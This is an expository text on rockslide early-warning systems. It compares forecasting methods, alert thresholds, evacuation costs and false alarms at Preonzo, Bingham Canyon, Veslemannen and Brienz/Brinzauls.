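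Forecasts of when the rock would collapse improved only shortly before it did. Petley (2016), in *Forecasting the time of failure*, describes an inverse velocity calculation by Simon Loew and colleagues that used data from 2006 to the end of 2011 and predicted failure in roughly 2012. In April 2012 the forecasts from individual sensors disagreed widely, and on several days all the faster sensors pointed to a collapse the next day. On 18 April, a curve fitted to the sensors' forecasts gave a 43% chance of failure within five days, but the rock collapsed 27 days later. On 14 May, the forecasts from 10 of 12 sensors were correct and the other two were a day late. These sensor forecasts were reconstructed afterwards, using only data from before each forecast date.

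The rock first fell onto the middle of the slope. Three hours later, that part gave way too, and an avalanche destroyed 23 hectares of forest before stopping at the edge of a basin that the canton had built to catch debris. Estimates of the volume that collapsed range from 210,000 to 300,000 cubic metres, out of a larger unstable mass.

The evacuated area had been a cautious guess. Willenberg and colleagues simulated falls of 260,000 and 680,000 cubic metres, with friction angles taken from similar Swiss rockslides. The debris stopped at the protective embankment only in the runs with the highest friction. In the others it reached the factories, and the larger fall could also bury the motorway. They assumed the rock would fall in one piece, which they called conservative. The American Surveyor's *Monitoring System Saves Lives in Rock Fall* (2012), an article promoting the maker of the total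 station, reports that nobody could predict whether the rock would reach the zone. The police closed the motorway as well as the cantonal roads.

### Where a threshold can come from

Thresholds are most commonly based on the slope's own history. At Torgiovannetto, an unstable slope in central Italy, engineers derived three threshold speeds from the most critical periods in the record. This takes account of local rock and weather, but until a slope has failed, its record contains only crises that did not end in failure, as at Vajont. Part of the Preonzo slope had already failed in 2002, but the rock that fell was badly broken up, while the rock that remained was much more solid. Even a threshold that correctly reflects the danger can be disruptive. At Veslemannen in Norway, Kristensen (2021) counts 16 evacuations at the red level.

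If a slope has no useful history, engineers can use an alert speed from other slopes, but the same speed may leave much less time on one slope than on another. The inverse velocity law fits two Italian landslides well with α = 2, but with different values of the constant A. At Mount Beni, where about 500,000 cubic metres fell in December 2002, the speed in centimetres a day was roughly 10 divided by the number of days left before failure. At Vajont it was 27 divided by the days left. Ten days before failure, Mount Beni was therefore moving at about 1 centimetre a day and Vajont at 2.7. A team at Mount Beni that used the Vajont speed as a ten-day warning would have had less than four days. Preonzo moved at almost 10 centimetres a day for about a week, a speed at which the Mount Beni formula leaves one day.

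The same formula can convert a required lead time into a threshold speed. If a village needs T days to evacuate, the threshold is 1/(A × T). With Mount Beni's A of 0.1 and three days to evacuate, that gives 3.3 centimetres a day. Engineers at the Ruinon landslide in northern Italy drew theoretical speed curves like this for each monitored part of the slope. But A and α have to be estimated from the acceleration itself, and by the time the team can estimate them well, much of the lead time may have passed.

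A third method detects when the slope starts to accelerate, whatever its speed. It compares two moving averages of the speed, a short one over the last few readings and a long one over three or four times as many. The first alarm starts when the short average rises above the long one and ends when it drops back below. A computer can do this for thousands of radar points at once, and the pattern of alarms on the map shows how large the moving area is.

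Noise can trigger false alarms in this test. Suppose a slope isn't accelerating, but the readings alternate between 4 and 5 mm a day. With averages over three and nine readings, the short average is 4.33 against 4.44 on one day and 4.67 against 4.56 on the next, so the alarm switches on and off daily. Longer averages prevent this, but they detect a real change later. On a debris slope on the Stromboli volcano, a test with 7 and 21 readings gave a first alarm on 8 July 2014, cancelled it, and gave another on 18 July. The slope collapsed on 7 August. At Mount Beni the alarm came on 12 August 2002 and stayed on for more than four months until the collapse. A village can't stay evacuated that long for a signal that shows only that the slope is moving faster than before. The test is suited to deciding when to monitor the slope more closely or bring in another radar.

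The last method sets the alarm by the forecast date. It takes the window between the short-average and long-average forecasts and extends it on each side by half the gap between them. If the forecasts are day 20 and day 24, the alarm starts on day 18. For Mount Beni, the window calculated on 2 December ran from 23 December to 2 January, and the slope fell on 28 December. For Stromboli, the window calculated three days before the collapse ran from 6 to 9 August, which included the actual date.

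These windows are given in days, which is what an official organising an evacuation needs. But both forecasts use the same readings, so they can agree and still be wrong. Smoothing the data also shifts the forecast date. At Mount Beni the raw data put the failure four and a half days too early, the short average about one day too early, and the long average more than four days too late, which is the dangerous error because the slope fails before the forecast date. These were back-analyses of failed slopes, so they don't show how often a window opens on a slope that then stabilises.

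The approach at Preonzo combined the methods sensibly. Thresholds set at low speeds, based on the slope's past movement, prompted the first assessment, and the crisis team based the evacuation on forecast dates and the weather. Officials can also use several thresholds to close a site in parts. They did this below a cliff at Gallivaggio in the Italian Alps, restricting traffic and access to a sanctuary. They forecast the time of the collapse several hours ahead, and nobody died when about 5,000 cubic metres fell, though the debris damaged the road and buildings.

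### How reliable was the Preonzo system?

The engineers who distinguish technical reliability from inherent reliability later applied the distinction to Preonzo. They measure a warning system's effectiveness as the share of the original risk that it removes. Because a warning lets people leave but leaves buildings exposed, effectiveness depends mainly on the chance that people are away when the rock falls.

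For the years of slow movement, the engineers drew a Bayesian network, the same kind of diagram as for Guadeloupe, linking each sensor to its battery, data logger and message. The chance that a part is out of order is roughly its failure rate multiplied by the repair time. They assumed 0.0005 failures a day, mostly from outside causes such as lightning, and one day to notice and repair each one, so a typical part is out of order 0.05% of the time. The weak point was the mobile phone network, which was unavailable 1.2% of the time, about four days a year, and had no backup. The outages mattered less because a separate control unit checked the sensors, batteries and network, and the geologists went to look at the slope themselves when there was a fault. With such low thresholds, the engineers put the chance of noticing a dangerous acceleration close to 100%.

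In the last days, the instruments themselves begin to break. Three of the five extensometers and every reflector on the fast-moving rock failed in the hours before the collapse. The engineers fitted a curve to these losses:

P(d) = 0.0005 + 0.689 × e^(−0.51 × d)

Here P is the chance that a sensor fails and d is the number of days before the collapse. P is about 0.5% ten days before, 5% five days before and 41% on the last day. The team is therefore more likely to lose instruments as its forecasts become more accurate.

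To study human judgment, the engineers invented two decision-makers with fixed rules and simulated the crisis 10,000 times, with between 5 and 50 sensors. In the simulations, a closure based on a forecast lasted two days and cost 200,000 francs, mostly in lost business at the factories. A closure ordered because too few sensors still worked lasted five days and cost 800,000 francs, including replacement equipment.

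| | Cautious | Risk-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sensors forecasting failure for the next day that triggers an evacuation | 20% | 50% |
| Also evacuates if the number of working sensors falls below | 6 | 3 |
| Chance that the zone is empty on the day of the collapse | close to 100% | 65 to 85% |
| The same chance from forecasts alone, with 10 sensors | 91% | 59% |
| The same chance from forecasts alone, with 30 sensors | 99% | 76% |
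| Lowest average cost of the crisis | 400,000 francs, with about 30 sensors | 215,000 francs, with 20 sensors |

Lowering the share of sensors from 50% to 20% thus does far more than tripling the number of sensors. Adding sensors also did little to reduce false alarms. Eight and nine days before the collapse, when the real team first closed the factories, the risk-tolerant decision-maker had a 35% chance of evacuating with 30 sensors and a 37% chance with 10. The slope was in fact speeding up in the rain, so extra sensors only confirmed the acceleration.

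The cautious rule costs about 185,000 francs more and makes it at least 15 percentage points more likely that the zone is empty when the slope collapses. At the 7 million francs per life assumed for the invented village, the extra cost is justified if an unwarned collapse would kill more than about 0.2 people on average. This estimate favours the cautious rule too much, because every simulated crisis ends in a collapse. If only one crisis in ten did, the break-even point would be about two deaths, which is still very few for a zone with 70 workers.

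The percentages are less trustworthy than the comparison. They come from one collapse, and the engineers used data from that same collapse to describe how accurate the forecasts were. The engineers also treated the sensors as independent, but at Preonzo the sensors all sat on the same rock and responded to the same rain, and in April the faster ones were wrong on the same days. Adding more sensors like these helps less than in the simulation.

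### Bingham Canyon: a pit that one company could empty

Mining engineers have set speed thresholds for pit walls for decades. In 1987, two of them proposed three threshold levels for one section of a coal mine, to decide when people and equipment should leave. Engineers at two gold mines in Nevada also successfully forecast three large slides. They forecast the largest, of 18 million cubic metres, three months ahead.

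Bingham Canyon, near Salt Lake City, is one of the largest open-pit mines in the world. Its operator, Rio Tinto's subsidiary Kennecott, monitored the walls with radar and knew that the north-eastern wall was accelerating. It withdrew its staff on 10 April 2013 after radar alarms. That evening about 65 million cubic metres came down in two slides an hour and a half apart, and nobody was hurt.

Both teams forecast the date of the collapse to within about a day, but neither knew how far the rock would go. At Bingham Canyon the slide ran further than planned for and caught haul trucks and shovels parked where the company thought they were safe. It caught no people, because they had left. At Preonzo the rock stopped short of factories that it had reached in most of the simulations.

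Kennecott's decision was easier than a mayor's because one company owned the instruments, employed the people in danger and paid for the lost production. Its managers could order staff out without negotiating with anyone. The staff lost no home, school or livestock, and would have gone home at the end of the shift anyway. The company's accountants could supply C in the cost-loss rule for any given day. An employer may still be tempted to keep digging, but it also loses its own people and equipment if it waits too long. At Vajont, by contrast, SADE would have paid for keeping the lake lower, but the people of Longarone faced most of the risk if it stayed full.

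### The price of a closed factory

At Preonzo, officials made the decision and six firms lost the business, as might happen in a village, but the cost was known, as at a mine. It was about 100,000 francs a day. If a collapse reaching the zone in working hours would kill half of the 70 employees, and they are there for roughly a quarter of the week, the average loss is about nine lives, valued at 60 million francs. A two-day closure costing 200,000 francs is then justified once the probability of a collapse reaching the zone is about 0.3%. This estimate leaves out the roads. Closing the zone only outside working hours would cost almost nothing, since it had a single flat with two residents. The rock fell before dawn, when few workers would have been there.

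One group of firms at Preonzo complained that repeated closures brought constant moves, stoppages and insecure jobs. After the collapse, part of the remaining rock was still moving at 5 to 6 centimetres a month, and heavy rain could turn the fallen debris into mudflows, as happened twice before the end of September. Canton Ticino expected more frequent evacuations and offered to help firms leave. It would pay 70% of the recognised costs, mostly with federal money, provided no new business took over their sites.

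The cost was 9 million francs, as much as 90 days of closure or about 140 years of monitoring would cost. Three firms with about 65 workers agreed to leave. Two others, with about 36 workers, chose to stay and accept that work would stop whenever the slope sped up.

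## Veslemannen, Norway, 2014 to 2019: repeated evacuations before one rockslide

Between October 2014 and September 2019, the few families at Lyngheim, in the Romsdalen valley in western Norway, had to leave home 16 times because of Veslemannen, a small and very active part of the mountain above them. The first 15 evacuations were false alarms. Veslemannen fell on 5 September 2019, during the sixteenth evacuation, and the debris stopped before it reached a building.

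### A small part of a large mountain

Veslemannen ("the little man") was a steep, north-facing part of Mannen, a mountain where more than 10 million cubic metres of rock creep towards the valley by up to a few centimetres a year. Geologists had monitored Mannen continuously since 2009, but their fixed radar had no view of Veslemannen. They discovered that Veslemannen was moving during a periodic radar survey in September 2014 (Skrede, Kristensen and colleagues, 2016, *Veslemannen*).

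*Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues, 2021) describes an unstable mass with loose blocks in its upper part, crushed rock in the middle and a more solid toe. The toe included Spiret, a pinnacle 15 to 35 metres high that supported the rock above it. The rock layers dipped steeply into the mountain, so the mass had no existing surface to slide on. The upper part could therefore move by metres, breaking up as it went, while the toe held.

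Eight adults and three children were in the danger area, along with three houses and a farm with 220 sheep, according to Talberg (2015), the municipality's emergency adviser. The Rauma railway also ran through it.

The Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate (NVE), a state agency, took over the monitoring service from a regional centre in January 2015. NVE sets one of four alert levels for each slope it watches, but the police chief orders evacuations. The municipality looks after evacuees, and the county governor coordinates the other agencies. The table follows a draft emergency plan for the whole mountain, Fylkesmannen i Møre og Romsdal's *Beredskapsplan for fjellskred frå Mannen* (2016).

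| Level | Movement | Agencies must be ready for a slide in | Main actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Steady, with the usual seasonal changes | No date; a slide is unlikely for months | Monitoring, planning, exercises |
| Yellow | Above the usual seasonal range | A month | Closer monitoring; nothing that affects residents directly |
| Orange | Clear acceleration | Two weeks | Move livestock and people who can't leave quickly; restrict traffic |
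| Red | A slide is "very likely" and close | 72 hours | Evacuate the whole zone within 12 hours |

The planners had planned for a slide of millions of cubic metres that could dam the river and flood the valley. They noted that the times could be shorter on very steep slopes. Veslemannen sped up within hours of heavy rain, and in 2016 NVE went straight from yellow to red.

### The first autumn

On 2 October 2014 the municipality announced that 10,000 to 40,000 cubic metres of rock were moving and that a slide would not reach the houses. On 22 October the geologists revised their estimates of the volume, speed and runout. The rock was moving at 7 to 8 millimetres a day, according to *Geologisk hendingsforløp og geofagleg handtering* (Blikra, 2015). Police closed the railway and asked the residents to leave.

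The minutes in Fylkesmannen i Møre og Romsdal's *Evalueringsmøte om Mannen (Veslemannen)* (2015) record that the police had been unsure whether to ask residents to leave or order them to, because the danger was not yet acute. The police asked, and the residents left their houses, though Talberg notes that two people slept on their properties. Three days later the police and the municipality used what Talberg calls "voluntary coercion" to get the farmer to move his sheep. The geologists declared the red level only on 26 October, and the police then banned everyone from the area.

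On 28 October the slope reached 4 millimetres an hour, or nearly 10 centimetres a day. Television crews waited for the fall, and the geologists plotted inverse speed to estimate when it would happen. Blikra gives speeds of 10 to 20 millimetres a day for 26 October and 20 to 70 for 28 October. If the slope sped up from 15 to 70 millimetres a day in those two days, a straight line through the inverse speeds reaches zero, the predicted time of collapse, about 13 hours later.

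Less rain fell than forecast, and it turned to snow. By 30 October the slope had slowed to 15 millimetres a day. On 10 November, 19 days after the evacuation, the geologists lowered the level to yellow, and the police let residents do necessary work on their properties.

### Why the inverse velocity line pointed to the wrong day

The inverse velocity method assumes that the forces on a slope stay roughly constant, so that any acceleration comes from damage inside it. At Veslemannen, most accelerations came from water. The upper part usually reached its top speed 2 to 12 hours after the heaviest rain, and the toe responded more than a day later. While rain was soaking in, inverse speed fell steeply towards zero. A forecaster who extended that trend was in effect assuming that the water pressure would keep rising, but inverse speed rose again when the rain stopped.

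The season mattered as much as the amount of water. Fast snowmelt in spring hardly moved the slope, while an ordinary storm in September could set off a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues propose that a frozen layer near the surface kept meltwater from reaching the sliding zone. The ice thawed during the summer, so storms had more and more effect until the ground froze again, usually in late October. Their temperature model also suggests that the slope lost most of its permafrost between 1970 and 2016. They think this loss may have weakened the slope but can't demonstrate it.

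After 2014 the team judged the method to be of little practical value on this slope and set the alert levels from speed thresholds instead.

### Sixteen red warnings

The table combines figures from Kristensen and colleagues with those in *4.5 years of monitoring the very active Veslemannen rockslide, Romsdalen, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Majala and Blikra, 2019). The 2019 figure for the toe is the five-year total minus the figures for the other years.

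| Year | Red warnings | Movement of the upper part | Movement of the toe | Most movement in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 and 2016 | 1 each year | about 0.8 m a year | about 0.1 m a year | 4 to 5 cm |
| 2017 | 2 | 1.9 m | 0.26 m | 24 cm |
| 2018 | 6 | 9 m | 1.2 m | 60 to 70 cm |
| 2019, to 5 September | 5 | more than 6 m | 2 to 3 m | at least 1.5 m a day on the last afternoon |

Movement followed much the same pattern each year. It began around June, grew through the summer, sped up sharply after storms and almost stopped once the ground froze. Residents left when the alert level rose to red and returned when it dropped. In September 2015 they heard during the day that an evacuation was likely, which made leaving much easier, according to the mayor, Hustad. Hustad's slides on the episode begin with the Norwegian for "here we go again". In 2016 the level jumped from yellow to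 red, which gave residents less time. That evacuation also came earlier in the year than the previous ones.

Some evacuations lasted only a few days. In 2017 residents were away from home from 5 to 8 October and again from 15 to 18 October. On 10 August 2018 NVE raised the alert level to orange because rain was forecast, then to red at five that afternoon. The rain totalled 52 millimetres, the upper part of the slope reached a speed of 40 centimetres a day and several small slides came down that night. The next day the slope was slowing and dry weather was forecast, so NVE (2018) lowered the level to yellow. The team sometimes raised the level early, based on a forecast, so that nobody had to move out at night.

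The authorities also eased the closures. In 2016 they let some trains through after a few days. In the last crisis, in 2019, the train driver, the police and NVE joined a conference call each time a train passed, while geologists watched the readings.

### Raising the threshold after every crisis

The team adjusted its speed thresholds at least once a year, usually upwards. In October 2014 the police evacuated the houses when the slope was moving at 7 to 8 millimetres a day. In November 2017 NVE lowered the hazard level to green with the upper part moving at about 8 millimetres a day and frost in the forecast (*Endring av farenivå for Veslemannen, 15. november 2017*, 2017). An undated report on the geology news site Geo365, apparently from August 2019, gives speeds of 18 centimetres a day for the upper part and 6 for the toe, when the level was still below red.

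The team had little choice, because a threshold of 8 millimetres a day would have kept the families away for most of the summer and autumn of 2018. The upper part moved 9 metres that year, an average of about 6 centimetres a day if spread over June to October.

But the lesson the team drew from each crisis was only partly right. As at Vajont, the slope's survival of one crisis did not show that it would survive the next, because each crisis broke more of the rock that held it. Raising the threshold each time lets people stay while a weakening slope moves faster and faster, and they may not learn that the threshold is too high until the slope collapses.

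The Norwegian team partly avoided this by coming to rely less on the fast upper part and more on the toe, which had to break before the mass could fall. For years the upper part had moved six to eight times as fast as the toe. That difference shrank in the final phase, and on the last day both parts moved at almost the same speed. Rockfalls from the toe had also begun to set off accelerations in dry weather. These signs have a physical meaning that speed alone lacks, but nobody knew in 2014 that the toe was the part to watch.

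Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning*, have since tried another way of separating the last crisis from the earlier ones, by checking whether the fastest speeds have become outliers from the statistical distribution that describes the rest of the record. They reran the Veslemannen data one day at a time, using only the readings available on each date. In the autumn of 2018 their scheme moved between yellow and orange. It went red only once, about three weeks before the failure, so the families would have left home once instead of 16 times.

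This is a better result than NVE's, but the comparison is not quite fair. Lei and Sornette designed the rules knowing the outcome, and all three slopes they tested had collapsed. Their scheme also stayed at orange almost continuously from November 2018 to mid-August 2019, including a winter when the slope barely moved. Under the Mannen plan, orange means moving livestock and being ready for a slide in two weeks. The radar points did not all give the final signal until 2 September, three days before the collapse.

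### Trying to bring it down

Veslemannen moved when it rained, so adding enough water might make it fall. The authorities looked into this in the autumn of 2014, and NVE prepared the equipment from 2016. NVE would pump water only at the red level, after people and animals had been evacuated. NVE (2017) noted that others had used water on boulders and small rock masses, but probably never on a rock mass this size.

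The first attempt began on the night of 5 October 2017. By the next morning the crew had pumped up 75,000 litres of water, according to *Norwegians try to cause landslide in unstable mountain* (2017). This is equivalent to 20 to 30 millimetres of rain over the area that eventually failed. The movement increased, but no large slide followed. When the alert level next rose to red, strong winds grounded the helicopters. The crew tried again on 17 October, but frost and snow had cut off the natural supply of water, and the pumping only kept the rock moving at its existing speed, as NVE (2017) reported that evening.

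An evaluation reported by Geo365 concluded that the crew would need far more water over a wider area. Movement in 2017 had also destroyed several extensometers, and replacing them was dangerous. NVE dropped the water plan for 2018 and focused on monitoring.

The other option was to protect the houses with an embankment, which would work regardless of the forecast. In 2019 NVE was considering building one in the winter or spring of 2020 if the slope had not fallen by then, Geo365 reported. Kristensen and colleagues write that, with today's knowledge, the agency might have built protection soon after the discovery. But in 2014 nobody expected five years of alarms, and the rock looked likely to fall within days.

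### The last two weeks

On 23 August 2019 the slope began to speed up gently, with no rain or snowmelt to explain it. NVE raised the alert level to orange on 28 August and to red on 31 August. The railway closed on the afternoon of 4 September. Rain began around midnight, and 19 millimetres had fallen by 15:00 on 5 September, far less than in the August 2018 storm, when the slope had held. The rock accelerated in three steps, at 06:00, 10:30 and 14:30, and reached 1.5 to 1.8 metres a day. After that it moved too fast for the radar to measure reliably. Spiret collapsed at 20:58, and most of the mass above it followed within minutes.

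This time the inverse velocity method worked fairly well. Lines fitted to the readings from 23 August up to the start of the rain give a failure time 12 to 42 hours after the real one. Lines fitted to the readings from the last day, during the rain, give about 16:00, five hours too early. Kristensen and colleagues think the slope was about to fail anyway and the rain brought the failure forward a little. They chose the time intervals after the event. The team used the speeds and the geologists' judgement to set the alert level, not the plots.

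About 54,000 cubic metres fell, less than half of the 120,000 to 180,000 that the geologists had feared. The moving area was smaller and shallower than they first assumed, and rockfalls had carried some of it away. Most of the debris stopped in the steep gully below, at the top of a large fan of old deposits. A few blocks reached the fan, and no building was hit.

### Who paid for leaving

Norwegian insurance was designed to cover damage, and the families at Lyngheim had no damage. Three months after the first evacuation, it was still unclear what their insurers would cover. Talberg says the municipality supported them until all the insurance settlements were in place, but he gives no amounts. Public agencies also had costs. A list of county grants, Statsforvalteren's *Omdisponering av 8 mill til Rauma (Mannen)*, shows 126,000 kroner for the municipality's expenses related to Mannen.

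The gap in cover remained in 2023, when a storm forced evacuations elsewhere in Norway. Finans Norge, the insurers' association, acknowledged uncertainty about who was liable. It urged its members to pay the reasonable expenses of evacuees whose homes were undamaged, but only after the tenth day of an evacuation, assuming that municipalities paid until then. Under that arrangement, insurers would have paid for part of the 2014 evacuation but nothing for those that lasted three days or less.

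### Did the families stop believing the warnings?

At the review meeting in January 2015, Gunn Walstad Sogge, one of the evacuees, described being thrown into a situation nobody had imagined. She found the long-term uncertainty as hard as the evacuation, because her family didn't know whether they could go on living there or develop the farm. She said the evacuees were satisfied with the municipality's help. After the failed pumping in 2017, the mayor told the state broadcaster NRK that everyone was disappointed to be left with the uncertainty, NewsInEnglish.no reported. The families refused to move permanently from land they had held for generations. On the night of the collapse, Sogge told NRK that they had "danced a victory dance", according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Mountain finally crashes down*.

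These complaints are about the mountain and about moving in and out. None of the accounts describes anyone refusing to leave in the later crises. Kristensen and colleagues, several of whom worked for NVE, credit the time the agency spent talking to residents, police and the press. That is plausible, but the police also banned entry and Civil Defence staff guarded the area, so residents had little freedom to ignore a red warning. The case involved only 11 people, so it can't show much about how others would behave. A questionnaire went to all 875 adults in four communities under a similar long-term threat. Among the 382 who replied, those with good relationships with experts were more willing to follow evacuation instructions.

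Most of the research on the "cry wolf" effect concerns American weather warnings. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies by region. In a 2009 study of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties in areas with more and fewer false alarms, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms went with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. The study didn't record how people responded to the warnings.

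Surveys have given mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in US counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although people's impressions of the false alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto published four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the south-eastern United States. The false alarm rate in a respondent's county did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Both studies relied on people's own reports of what they did.

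Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published a laboratory experiment in 2015 in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated in a frost cost much more. A computer gave advice, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. Participants made worse decisions when the rate of these false alarms was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice. The stakes were small, and the experiment did not involve evacuation.

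The hurricane evidence is closest to Veslemannen, because people had to leave their homes. In the summer of 1996, officials told people on the coasts of North and South Carolina to evacuate for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, for Hurricane Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether they left for Fran.

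These studies suggest that false alarms do some harm when warnings are frequent and impersonal and people decide alone within minutes. They are weaker evidence about a few families who know the geologist by name and can hear the rocks falling. At Veslemannen the harm was mostly to daily life. Agency staff also grew tired, and in 2019 NVE stopped sending people to the valley for every orange or red level and ended its daily press briefings there.

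### A false alarm or a justified evacuation

NVE doesn't regard the first 15 warnings as false. Kristensen and colleagues explain that the agency was announcing a high hazard, not forecasting a slide. That distinction is fair, but the agencies' wording blurred it. Under the 2016 draft plan, red meant that a slide was "very likely" and close, yet only one of the 16 warnings, about 6%, ended in a slide. Residents who took the plan literally had reason to feel misled. Stating even a rough probability would have been more honest, and LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests that it would also have made people more willing to comply.

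An evacuation is justified if the probability of a deadly slide, on the evidence available that day, is higher than the cost-loss ratio, so a 6% chance can be ample reason to leave. For 11 people away for five days, on the assumptions used for the invented Swiss village, the ratio is about 1 in 4,700, before counting the cost of the closed railway. By that standard the October 2014 evacuation was right, although the forecast behind it was wrong. The geologists had known the slope for a month, it had sped up about tenfold in under a week, and they had no record of earlier crises to suggest that it would stop. Havtil's *Commanding a high state of alert* reports that Blikra, the head geologist, still thought afterwards that he had been right to warn.

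The decision to evacuate should depend on the probability of rock reaching the houses, which is lower than the probability of a collapse. NVE's red warnings were a much better guide to whether the slope would collapse than to whether rock would reach the houses. The sixteenth evacuation counts as a hit because the slope fell while the families were away, but the debris would have missed them had they stayed at home.

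## Brienz/Brinzauls, Switzerland: two evacuations and the question of return

Brienz/Brinzauls, a village of fewer than 100 people in the Swiss canton of Graubünden, was evacuated for 52 days in 2023 and for 62 weeks from November 2024, whereas the evacuations below Veslemannen lasted days or weeks. The second time, the authorities found it much harder to decide when residents could return than to decide that they should leave.

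### A sliding village below a faster slope

Brienz stands on a landslide of nearly 170 million cubic metres of rock and debris, which extends from pastures at about 1,900 metres down to the river Albula at 870 metres. Kanton Graubünden's *Verpflichtungskredit Projekt Teilumsiedlung Brienz / Brinzauls*, an August 2025 request to the cantonal parliament, divides the landslide into a lower part, which carries the village, and an upper part, which can drop rock on it. The lower part moved a few centimetres a year until the end of the 20th century. By 2015 it was moving at almost 50 centimetres a year, and in autumn 2024 at about 250. This movement damages houses and roads, but the danger to life comes from rock falling from the upper part.

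The upper part consists of several blocks that move at different speeds. One of them, about 2 million cubic metres and 50 metres thick, began to accelerate in 2018. Local people called it the Insel, German for "island". In September 2022 geologists estimated a 60% chance that it would come down through faster sliding with more rockfall, a 30% chance of a moderately rapid debris slide and a 10% chance of a very rapid rock avalanche (Loew, Huwiler and colleagues, 2023, *Summary of the 15 June 2023 Brienz/Brinzauls rockslide collapse*).

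These figures describe how the slope would fail, not when. Aaron, de Palézieux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic analysis of flowlike landslides at Brienz/Brinzauls, Graubünden, Switzerland* that a risk forecast needs the speed of the falling mass as well as the area it could hit. By the cost-loss rule, a 10% chance of an avalanche was ample reason to evacuate the village once a collapse looked near.

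### Yellow, orange, red and blue

Brienz is in the municipality of Albula/Alvra, which has its own early warning service and orders the evacuations. In March 2023 the monitoring team completed a protocol with alarm thresholds. Loew and colleagues don't give the values, but the public announcements show how the municipality used each phase. The table draws on reports by Swissinfo and the forecasting service Weather & Radar.

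| Phase | When the municipality used it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | November 2024, after a sharp acceleration | Prepare to leave; no date yet |
| Orange | May 2023, with a collapse expected in one to three weeks | Leave within three days; daytime visits if the danger allows |
| Red | From 12 May 2023 and 17 November 2024, and again after rain in 2025 | Nobody may enter the village |
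| Blue | If a large slide is likely within a day | The valley road and part of the railway close too |

The orange and blue alert levels depend on the estimated time left before failure, so they are only as reliable as that estimate. For five weeks in 2023, forecasts put the collapse "one to three weeks" away.

Slow movement allows authorities to warn residents well in advance. In April 2023 the council told residents that they would have to leave by the end of the year, according to IamExpat's *Locals in Swiss town told to evacuate as major landslide threatens*. The early warning service recommended the evacuation on 8 May, according to SCNAT's *Ursachen und Gefahrenmanagement der Rutschung von Brienz/Brinzauls*. The municipality announced it the next day, and from the evening of 12 May nobody was allowed to stay overnight in the village.

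### Five weeks of waiting

Officials expected the Insel to fall seven to 24 days after the announcement, which meant by 2 June. It fell on the night of 15 June, 13 days after that date.

The Insel was already moving at more than 10 centimetres a day at the start of May. Mount Beni collapsed about a day after reaching that speed, but the Insel took more than five weeks to collapse. In that time it reached speeds of up to 80 metres a day, 400 times the highest speed on Monte Toc's last day.

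The inverse velocity method was little help. Loew and colleagues report that α, the exponent in the failure law, kept changing, so the team had to revise every forecast. They suspected that α changed because the brittle dolomite in the block was breaking up while the block's base slid on crushed rock that resists more strongly the faster it shears.

A later study by Robert Kenner of the Swiss snow and avalanche institute SLF and the geologists responsible for the slope found another cause. idw's *Die Schuttbremse von Brienz* (2026) describes how the Insel block ran into an old heap of scree at its eastern foot. The block's acceleration eased as it pushed the top of the heap over the debris below. After a few days a new sliding surface formed further down in the scree, and the block accelerated more strongly again. This happened several times and probably delayed the collapse by weeks.

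On an inverse velocity plot, each easing flattens the line and makes the forecast date later, while each new sliding surface steepens the line and makes the date earlier. The finding also fits what the monitoring team had noticed on the radar images at the time. The moving area kept growing at its edges, and nobody could tell whether the block was pushing the debris beside it or the failure surface in the bedrock was spreading. Forecasters can look for a heap of debris at the foot of a slope before a collapse, but working out how long it will hold is much harder, and Kenner's team did so only afterwards.

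The wait put the forecasters under pressure. The slope was live-streamed on YouTube, and a landslide specialist writing in The Conversation was sure that the people responsible had had "many sleepless nights". By 2 June the residents had been away for three weeks and the forecast had failed. If the municipality had assumed that the danger ended with the forecast window, people would have moved back just before the block's final acceleration.

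On 15 June, at 15:37, a large part of the bulging toe broke off. From about 22:00 people across the whole valley could hear rock falling, and at 23:36 the block collapsed. The debris stopped 35 metres from the school. A week later Loew and colleagues put the volume at 1.2 million cubic metres, but *Structural and Dynamic Evolution of Compound Rockslides* (Schneider, Loew and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 million. As at Veslemannen, the rock would have missed the residents if they had stayed, but no runout model is accurate enough to justify relying on a margin of 35 metres.

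Residents returned in stages. From 26 June they could visit by day with a permit, although the water supply was still uncertain, Swissinfo reported. On 3 July the municipality lifted the evacuation and declared the village "safe again", according to RTÉ. The municipality kept an area to the north closed, with fines of up to 5,000 francs for anyone who entered.

### November 2024: a different mass

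Sixteen months later, the danger came from another part of the slope. Between about June and October 2024, a heap of debris high above the village had begun moving faster and separated from the ground around it. The canton had finished a new map of rockfall hazards that summer but had not rated this heap because nobody yet considered it dangerous.

Up to 1.2 million cubic metres of rock were moving. If the rock sped up enough, it could slide past the 2023 debris and reach the houses, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss village Brienz to be evacuated due to rockslide risk*. The council ordered everyone out by 13:00 on 17 November and said the evacuation would probably last several months. The rock was then moving at 20 to 35 centimetres a day. Farmers moved their livestock, and workers dismantled the church's 500-year-old altar and drove it away for the second time in two years. Even the fire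 brigade could enter only if the early warning service and the incident command judged it safe, according to Swissinfo's *No entry from Sunday to Swiss village threatened by landslide*.

| Date | On the slope | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2024 | Debris moving at 20 to 35 cm a day | Village closed |
| Easter 2025 | More movement expected after rain | Weekend visits due to start, but Good Friday cancelled |
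| After Whitsun 2025 | Rain; part of the rock plateau above the village speeds up | Back to red, visits stopped |
| 27 November 2025 | The eastern plateau has largely broken into rubble | Still closed |
| Late December 2025 | Debris slowing further | Still closed |
| 26 January 2026 | Movement well down over several weeks | Evacuation lifted |

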